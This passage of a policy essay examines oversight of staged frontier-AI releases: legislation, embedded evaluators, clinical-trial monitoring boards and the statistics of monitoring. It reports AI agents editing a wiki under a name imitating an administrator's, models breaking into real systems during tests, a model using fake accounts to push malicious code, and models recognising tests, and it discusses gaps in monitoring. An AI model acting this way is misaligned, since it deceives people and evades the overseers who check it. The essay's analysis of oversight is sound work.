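Lack of expertise is a more serious objection. Developers know their own models best and pay salaries that governments struggle to match. But CAISI tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the US government has some capable people. It is harder to make sure that the official who decides listens to them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must consult the department's head of AI security but may overrule that person. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only if the department has published relevant methods. A Secretary could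 therefore avoid the assessment by leaving the methods unpublished.

Warner's July bill would bring in outside knowledge through an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would work out which capabilities make a model dangerous. Some of its members would be experts who work for AI developers. Including them would make the board better informed, but also more likely to end up serving the companies it is supposed to check. Members would have to disclose their financial interests and could not vote on matters from which they or their employer would directly benefit. These rules would cover obvious conflicts of interest, but not an expert's hope of working for a developer later.

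The harm from a slow regulator depends on the power it has. Delay keeps a model from people who would benefit from it if developers need prior approval, but leaves a dangerous model in use if the regulator can only halt a deployment. A fixed deadline helps in both cases, though the law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Under the Kill Switch Act, for example, the Secretary has five days to reconsider an order, and failing to respond counts as a refusal.

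Political abuse worries me more than delay would suggest, given the events of 2026.

An official with the power to halt a model could use it to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to favour its rival. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to his office (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Opaque standards make abuse hard to detect, because nobody can compare a decision with the rule behind it.

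The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. Each order must describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any correction that would remove the risk. Congress must get a copy within three days. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that the evidence supports it.

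These rules would have improved the handling of Fable 5 in June, because the order itself would have had to include an explanation of the security concern and the conditions for ending the restrictions.

Court review would have helped much less. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Fable was offline for 19 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole episode. If no final order had followed, no court would have ruled on whether the evidence justified it. The Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary chose, would have run the hearing, so it would not have been independent. The Kill Switch Act is better on court review because a developer could go to a federal appeals court immediately, though the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

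The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other authority to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop them from getting around the Act's protections, but they could give a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the model. The Commerce Department did something close to this in June. The clause would also do little about informal pressure, since companies can already refuse requests that have no legal force, and OpenAI still delayed GPT-5.6.

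For an ordinary expansion, a regulator may need only the power to pause it for a week or two, with written reasons, while examining evidence from the current stage. That is a more modest power than any in these two House bills. A short pause harms a developer less than a shutdown, so the law could require less than proof of imminent catastrophe. The pause would have to end on a fixed date, and the developer would need to be able to challenge it in court before then. Otherwise an official could issue one pause after another and gain a power of prior approval that the legislature had not granted.

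## Could an independent body decide?

A developer wants to sell its model, and an official may want to favour or punish a company. A body independent of both could judge an expansion without either motive. Anthropic's policy already suggests that third parties should probably judge developers' safety arguments. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but those evaluators cannot stop a release.

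### What independence consists of

Independence depends partly on who appoints and pays a body. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate. But an evaluator with no equity still depends on the developer, which can end its access. Personal ties matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

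An independent body also needs enough information to form its own opinion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose earlier in development. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, which an outsider cannot check by prompting the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment. The developer holds nearly all the evidence from real use that is relevant to an expansion.

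The right to publish gives a body influence even if it has no formal power. A company can easily ignore private advice, but it will find that harder if customers, journalists and legislators can read the same advice.

The last test is whether the body can veto a launch or only advise. A veto works even when executives are determined to launch, but it does little if the body sees only what those executives choose to present.

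### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power of any such body. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, and Altman left the committee that September. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

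OpenAI's leadership decides on a release and briefs the committee, and the release goes ahead unless the committee vetoes it. Opening a model from 20 partners to the public would surely count as a release, but loosening a filter might not. The committee's members are also directors of a foundation whose wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as OpenAI's own choice, so that case is no evidence of what the committee would do if it opposed a launch that executives wanted.

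Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of the company but has less say over releases. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees hold no shares in the company, choose their own successors and can elect a majority of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change these rules without the trustees' consent. Risk Reports need the trust's approval only if they rely heavily on marginal risk. The trust could replace directors who allowed reckless expansions, but that would take far longer than opening a model to the public.

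### Evaluators inside the companies

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into them.

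Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison holds for access but not for power, because a bank examiner works for a public agency that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

A METR report from November, on the speed of Anthropic's research rather than on a release, shows how much the redactions can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its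 main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the redacted information with the committee because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The worry about speeding up rivals is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but withholding the information means that even a parliamentary committee has to take METR's word for much of what it found.

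OpenAI's version is narrower. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

According to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

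Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

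Outside researchers objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees from reporting that managers had ignored a warning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

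Timing could be a bigger problem for release decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a jailbreak that criminals could copy. But the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, so even after a short delay, a critical report could come out too late to influence the decision. The first assessments also focus on models during training and internal use, and none of the groups has the job of advising on wider access.

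Of these bodies, only OpenAI's committee has a general power to stop a release. Anthropic's trust can do so in one kind of case, and the evaluators cannot do so at all.

| Body | Who chooses its members, and their financial ties | What it can see | May it publish? | Can it stop an expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Foundation board; the foundation owns OpenAI shares | Company briefings and Transluce's unredacted findings | No announced right | Yes, if the expansion counts as a release |
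| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees; no shares in Anthropic | Risk Reports, usually after approval | No announced right | Only by refusing a report in which marginal risk plays a major role |
| METR at Anthropic | METR; no payment for its November report | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Yes, with redactions | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval; no payment | Selected models, tests and records | Yes, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | No |

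The evaluator Transluce gives its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has a veto. Transluce can also raise disputes about access with the committee. The committee therefore gets evidence that OpenAI's executives have not filtered. If OpenAI asked an assessor to report to the committee before each major expansion, the committee would have much better information when deciding whether to use its veto.

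### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

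*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies promised. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

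The accord contains no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds that a company's safeguards are failing, it reports to the board committee, but nobody has the job of making the committee act. The accord does not require a company to wait for the auditor before widening access.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the ten-person board only as something he was considering. Such a board could become the enforcer that the agreement lacks. If the president chose its members, however, it would be independent of the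 companies but not of the government.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. According to the accord, turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Until then, its main effect is probably to embarrass any signatory that has no outside auditor.

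### A veto that a company bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a Deployment Safety Board with members from both companies. It had a stronger role than any auditor under the accord because it was supposed to approve the release of their most capable models, including GPT-4.

In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode publicly in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's model, then acknowledged that small tests had used an early version before the safety board had reviewed them. OpenAI's directors reportedly heard about the tests from an employee, not from Altman. Kokotajlo said the safety board did nothing to stop the new Bing's wider launch after it found out about the tests.

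The board was hardly independent, since both companies had an interest in launching. But a more independent board could have failed in the same way, because Microsoft had the model and could switch it on for users without asking anyone. Someone at Microsoft may also have thought the tests too small to need approval. A body with a veto therefore needs a clear definition of what counts as an expansion, and a way to learn about one before it happens. A developer could, for example, set up its systems so that nobody can open a model to a new group of users until the body has recorded its consent.

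### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

Medicine has long used outside advisers to help decide whether to continue something that may be harming people. A data and safety monitoring board is a small group, usually of doctors and at least one statistician, that reviews the results of a clinical trial while it is running. The sponsor, often a drug company, normally appoints and pays the members, who must have no significant financial interest in the outcome.

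A charter sets out the board's duties before the board sees any results. The charter covers conflicts of interest, how often the board meets, what data it receives and often how large a difference between groups would justify stopping the trial. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A separate statistician prepares the interim results for each group and shows them to the board but not to the sponsor. The board then recommends that the sponsor continue, change, pause or stop the trial.

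In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients. Half took it with an established cholesterol drug, and half took the established drug alone. On 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib was one of the most important compounds of its generation. Two days later the trial's monitoring board told the company that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

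Pfizer could have refused, because the sponsor makes the final decision. When a sponsor disagrees with its board, the two usually discuss the data, and the sponsor may ask for further analysis. But a sponsor that overrides a safety recommendation has to answer to the ethics committees that approved the trial, and later to the regulator whose approval it needs to sell the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration expects sponsors to tell it about their boards' safety recommendations. Board members can also resign, which others would notice.

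A dispute over AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine shows how a board's concern can reach the public. On 22 March 2021 the company announced that the vaccine had been 79% effective in a large, mainly American trial. The trial's monitoring board wrote to the company and US health agencies, warning that the figure might be based on outdated data, and one of the agencies made the concern public within about a day. On 25 March AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The company made the correction quickly because the board had written to public agencies as well as to the company.

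### What carries over to AI

A developer could copy much of this procedure. It could give an outside body a charter before a limited release begins, send it the misuse and monitoring data as they come in, and ask for a written recommendation before each expansion. The developer would still make the final decision, but if it overrode the advice, it would have to publish its reasons and inform the government. This would take days rather than months and would not need a new law.

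A board overseeing a frontier model would have much weaker evidence than one overseeing a clinical trial. The torcetrapib board could compare deaths in two similar groups of patients. A frontier model has no comparable control group, most of its potential victims are not users, and a successful attacker will try to stay hidden. The board would often have to base its advice on a few ambiguous incidents, so its members would disagree more often and the developer could dispute their advice more easily.

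A monitoring board also gets some of its influence from seeing results that the sponsor cannot see. AI developers run the servers and see everything first, as they must to respond to attacks. Without a regulator at the end of the process, a developer also loses less by ignoring advice than a sponsor does.

People who join a clinical trial have agreed to take a risk, but most of the people a misused model could harm have not. This is a reason to give an AI board more than an advisory role, at least for expansions the developer could not fully reverse. A veto would be easier to justify for publishing a model's weights than for giving another hundred vetted companies access.

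### Access, expertise and liability

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a harsh report on one could make the other more cautious about what it shares. Refusing payment removes financial pressure but not the dependence on access. A legal right to access would solve much of the problem, as would a fixed term that the developer could not cut short. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A proposal from a company under evaluation warrants some scepticism, but a legislature could adopt the useful parts.

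The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix quickly. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are reviewing, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. The software around a model also matters, because a weaker model with better tools can outperform a stronger one. Six people cannot check all of this for every expansion at a company that releases models every few weeks, but they could concentrate on the few expansions that matter most, such as general availability for a model rated "High" for cyber risk. Many suitable experts have worked for a developer or hope to, so a strict ban on past ties would shrink a small pool further. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which seems a reasonable compromise.

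Liability for a wrong decision is also unclear. If a body approved an expansion and an attacker then used the model to shut down a hospital, the victims might sue the body as well as the developer. If it blocked a harmless model, the developer might sue over lost sales. A small nonprofit could not survive either lawsuit, and fear of being sued could push its advice towards whichever mistake was less likely to end in court. Sponsors of clinical trials often promise to cover monitoring board members' legal costs for this reason. An AI developer could do the same, if the promise did not depend on what the body recommended. The developer should stay liable for harm even when the body approved the expansion, because otherwise it could use the approval to avoid paying for that harm.

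## What can monitoring of a limited release show?

A developer, a regulator and an outside board would all have to start from the same records of what users did with the model during its current stage and what went wrong. These records can reveal a problem, but they are much weaker evidence that none exists, especially when the next stage is far larger or admits different people.

### The kinds of evidence

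| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed misuse | Harmful use that got past the safeguards | Misuse that nobody traced to the model |
| Attempted misuse | How many people try, and what they want | Attempts that look like ordinary work |
| Successful jailbreaks | Weak points in the safeguards | Jailbreaks whose finders keep them secret |
| Unwanted model actions | How often the model oversteps what its user asked | Actions that leave no record |
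| Safeguard false alarms | The burden on honest users | Users who give up without complaining |
| Outside incident reports | Harm that appears beyond the developer's servers | Victims who don't know that an AI model was involved |
| Benefits, such as flaws repaired | What the current stage achieves | What the same people would have achieved without the model |

Attempted misuse is the hardest of these to interpret. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an October post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Blocked attempts suggest both that the filter is working and that some users are trying to misuse the model. If the number of blocked attempts doubles, there may be twice as many attackers, or the filter may have improved. Monitoring also tends to find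 only the misuse that somebody thought to look for, and Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Reviewers need to grade unwanted actions by severity as well as count them. METR (2026) plots incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond its user's intended limits and how deceptive it was. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file scores low on both, while one that breaks out of its test environment and hides the fact scores high. A single case of the second kind should worry a reviewer more than hundreds of deleted files.

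Outside reports can catch what a developer's own monitoring misses, but they often come late. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to coordinate on tasks. From 26 May, they made some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. The incident became public only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months, according to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*. Before September, anyone who relied on public reports would have thought there had been no incidents.

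### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a stage ends without a single known incident. A simple calculation shows how high the true rate of incidents could still be.

Suppose every session has the same chance *p* of an incident, independent of the other sessions. The chance that *n* sessions all pass without an incident is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so if the true rate were above 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no incidents. Seeing none in *n* sessions therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

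Two million clean sessions therefore leave an upper bound of 1.5 incidents per million. A popular model could have a billion sessions after general release, which would contain 1,500 incidents at that rate. The true number may be lower, even zero, but two million clean sessions are too few to rule out 1,500.

The bound on the number of incidents in the next stage depends only on how much larger that stage is. For a 500-fold expansion, from two million sessions to a billion, the bound is 3 × 500, or 1,500 incidents. For a tenfold expansion, it is about 30. This is a good argument for expanding in several smaller steps, at least for harms that a developer can notice and stop. For a harm as serious as a multi-billion-dollar bank theft, even 30 incidents would be far too many, and no practical number of sessions without an incident would be enough. A developer would need three billion such sessions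 to bring the bound down to one incident in a billion.

A single incident raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The bigger change is that everyone now knows the rate is not zero and can look for the cause. Both figures assume that the developer checks the data only once, at a time chosen beforehand, because repeated checks make a lucky clean record more likely.

### Incidents that monitoring fails to catch

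The calculation so far assumes that monitoring detects every incident. If it detects only a fraction *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). If it detects half, the bound doubles to 3 per million, and the billion sessions could include 3,000 incidents.

A developer can estimate *d* by having testers stage attacks without warning the monitoring team, then counting how many the team reports. By the rule of three, monitors who catch all of 50 staged attacks could still be missing up to 6% of attacks like those. They are probably missing a larger share of real attacks, because real attackers use methods the testers did not think of.

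Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case of imperfect detection in the company's search of its own records last summer. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests meant to run without internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. It missed a fourth because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR.

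Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first search had caught three of the four known incidents. With so few cases, its true detection rate could have been anywhere from about 20% to 99%. It missed the fourth because it did not cover the relevant records, a gap that a better monitor would not have fixed. Sessions that nobody could have checked, such as those of customers whose data Anthropic does not keep, should therefore count towards *n* only if a filter screened them as they happened. In the second search, 9.2 million flags led to four incidents, so a raw count of flags is a poor guide to the number of incidents.

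Gaps in monitoring can last a long time. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another case from the same document, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. A developer that discovers such a gap should stop counting the affected sessions as free of incidents, even if this delays the launch.

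### Why the next group of users is different

A bound calculated with the rule of three holds at a new stage only if the new sessions resemble the old ones. In a staged release they usually don't, because the developer chose the first users for being unlikely to cause trouble.

If vetting keeps out malicious users, monitoring will find no attacks whether the safeguards are strong or weak. For example, if none of 1,000 vetted users is malicious but one in 100,000 members of the public is, opening the model to ten million people would bring in about 100 attackers. The limited release would not have tested the safeguards against any of their methods.

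Sessions by the same user are not independent either. GPT-5.6 had about 20 preview partners, who may have run a very large number of sessions. But for judging whether organisations like these can be trusted with the model, the sample size is only about 20. Even if OpenAI had picked 20 partners at random from everyone who might apply, and all of them had proved honest, the upper bound on the share of untrustworthy organisations would be about 14%.

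Attackers also adapt, so the rate of incidents does not stay constant. If one person finds a jailbreak and posts it online, thousands can use it the next day. Expansion adds both people who will look for jailbreaks and people who will use them. A clean record from a hosted model would be even weaker evidence about published weights, which people can alter. Toh and Jain argue that even an evaluation of the original model is weak evidence about altered versions.

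Rare catastrophes will usually not appear in a small stage. If one session in ten million led to a disaster, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing none in two million sessions, but a billion sessions would contain about 100. A short stage can also end before harm is discovered. Victims can take months to discover a break-in, and the limited stages of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon lasted 13 days each.

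Some evidence from a limited release does apply to a wider one. Whether a model oversteps its instructions in ordinary coding work depends more on the task than on the user's motives, so partners whose tasks resemble the public's can provide a useful estimate of how often it will do so. A developer could also learn more from a stage by admitting a small random sample of the customers who would get access next and monitoring them closely. The sample would include roughly the same share of malicious users as that larger group. It would still be too small to reveal rare attacks, but it would avoid most of the selection bias.

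### What deliberate tests can answer

How often something goes wrong depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how often the model or its safeguards fail in them. Monitoring is a good way to measure how often the situations arise. But it can provide evidence about the failure rate only when they happen to occur, whereas testers can create them as many times as they like.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's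 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Nine of the 43 runs (21%) showed the behaviour, so the true rate in that set-up was probably between about a tenth and a third. This is enough to show that the behaviour was not a fluke. Millions of ordinary sessions might not have shown that if few of them involved a hacking task and an open connection. If none of the 43 runs had shown the behaviour, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7%, by the rule of three.

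Customers would not see the 21% rate, because the institute tested the model without the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5, the public version, and because most customers never ask for anything similar. To estimate the risk from an expansion, a reviewer would also need monitoring data on how often users set up comparable tasks and another test of how often the safeguards intervene.

Tests can also show what the model can do if every safeguard fails, how long a skilled attacker needs to find a way past the safeguards, and whether the monitors would notice. These questions matter more for misuse, and a limited release to honest users answers none of them. But testers find only what they think to look for, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed.

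A test result also matters only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, as Anthropic's alignment researchers point out, and they add that simulated deployments never copy real use perfectly. Models often recognise tests, which weakens the results. For example, the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests.

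It also matters who judges the test results. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. The objection applies at least as strongly to a developer that designs, runs and judges its own tests before a launch it wants.

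### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts so far to use tests and monitoring to support a conclusion about risk. In its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It adds that monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

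Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR staff got their wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

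Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July was low. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

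The reasons for a risk rating matter more for later decisions than the rating itself. If a rating is low because the model can't cause a catastrophe, the model is safe in that respect with any number of users, but the reassurance lasts only until a more capable model replaces it. If the method would have produced a "low" rating even when the risk was higher, the rating is weak evidence. A clean record from hand-picked users is weak evidence about safeguards for the same reason.

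An earlier correction suggests that outsiders should read claims about monitoring carefully. In April, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to say that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a reader of the first version would have assumed a higher detection rate than the tests supported.

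METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk from models that automate research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk had been very low in February but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on its tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

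These reviews do not settle whether Anthropic should give more people access to a model, because they concern misalignment and automated research, where Anthropic expects the greater danger to come from use inside the company, and do not measure how well the safeguards withstand criminals. They do show how much risk assessment currently relies on expert judgement in place of measurement. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. For a decision to expand access, that would mean publishing at least the number of sessions monitored, the estimated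 detection rate and the incidents found.

### What should count, and how much

The list runs from the strongest reasons to expand to the strongest reasons to hold.

- Strongly for: realistic tests, checked by someone other than the developer, find that the model could not do serious harm even if its safeguards failed.
- Fairly strongly for: skilled attackers with plenty of time fail to get past the safeguards that the next group of users will face, and the monitors catch nearly all staged attacks.
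- Moderately for: a random sample of the next group has used the model without incident, and the bound 3/(*dn*), multiplied by the expected number of new sessions, gives a tolerable number of incidents.
- Moderately for: users in the current stage have achieved real benefits, such as repairs that people have installed, and the new users would probably achieve similar ones.
- Weakly for: vetted users have a clean record. This says something about the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks and very little about misuse.
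- Not at all: counts of flags or blocked attempts without the number of sessions and the detection rate, clean sessions that nobody could have checked, and a lack of outside reports after only a few days.
- Not for expansion in itself: many false alarms. They are a reason to make the filters more accurate, and a looser filter needs its own justification.
- Moderately against: a minor incident whose cause the developer has not yet found.
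- Strongly against: a gap in monitoring that covered much of the stage. The developer should close it and start the count again.
- Decisively against, until the developer has fixed the problem and testers have tried again: a repeatable jailbreak that unlocks serious harm, or a model that knowingly exceeds its limits and conceals it.

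## Should the criteria be fixed in advance?

A developer may agree that a serious jailbreak should stop an expansion and that a clean record from vetted users proves little, but still wait to see the results before deciding what counts as good enough. It could instead write down in advance which results would justify the next stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

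### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply. The extra work is worthwhile when similar decisions come up often, while standards suit cases that are rare or very different from one another.

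On this view, rules suit some expansions better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI routinely admit vetted organisations, and the cases are similar. Giving the public access to a model with a new dangerous ability is rarer, and a good rule for it would be harder to write. Who applies the criteria also matters, because a developer judging its own launch has a stake in the result, unlike a court applying a standard.

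Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the distinction to frontier AI, using "principles" for what Kaplow calls standards. They recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, and move towards rules over time. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Detailed rules could soon be out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes.

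This advice depends on close oversight, because Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and they want regulators and third parties to monitor compliance. For most expansions today, nobody outside the company has that job, so a principle such as "expand only when the risk is acceptable" leaves the decision to the executives who want to launch. Until someone else can judge compliance, the general argument for principles understates the case for fixed criteria.

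### Checking until the data look good

Even an honest developer can mislead itself by checking its data repeatedly and stopping when the results look good. Suppose a researcher tests a drug that does nothing, using a 5% significance level. With a single check, there is a 5% chance that the results will look good by luck. If the researcher checks five times at even intervals as data come in, and stops at the first good result, that chance rises to about 14%.

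Statisticians correct for this with group-sequential designs, which fix the number of checks beforehand and set a stricter threshold for each. A common version, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, measures a result by *z*, the number of standard errors between it and no effect. An ordinary single test needs a *z* of 1.96. At check *k* out of *K*, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold is

*z*<sub>k</sub> = *C* × √(*K*/*k*)

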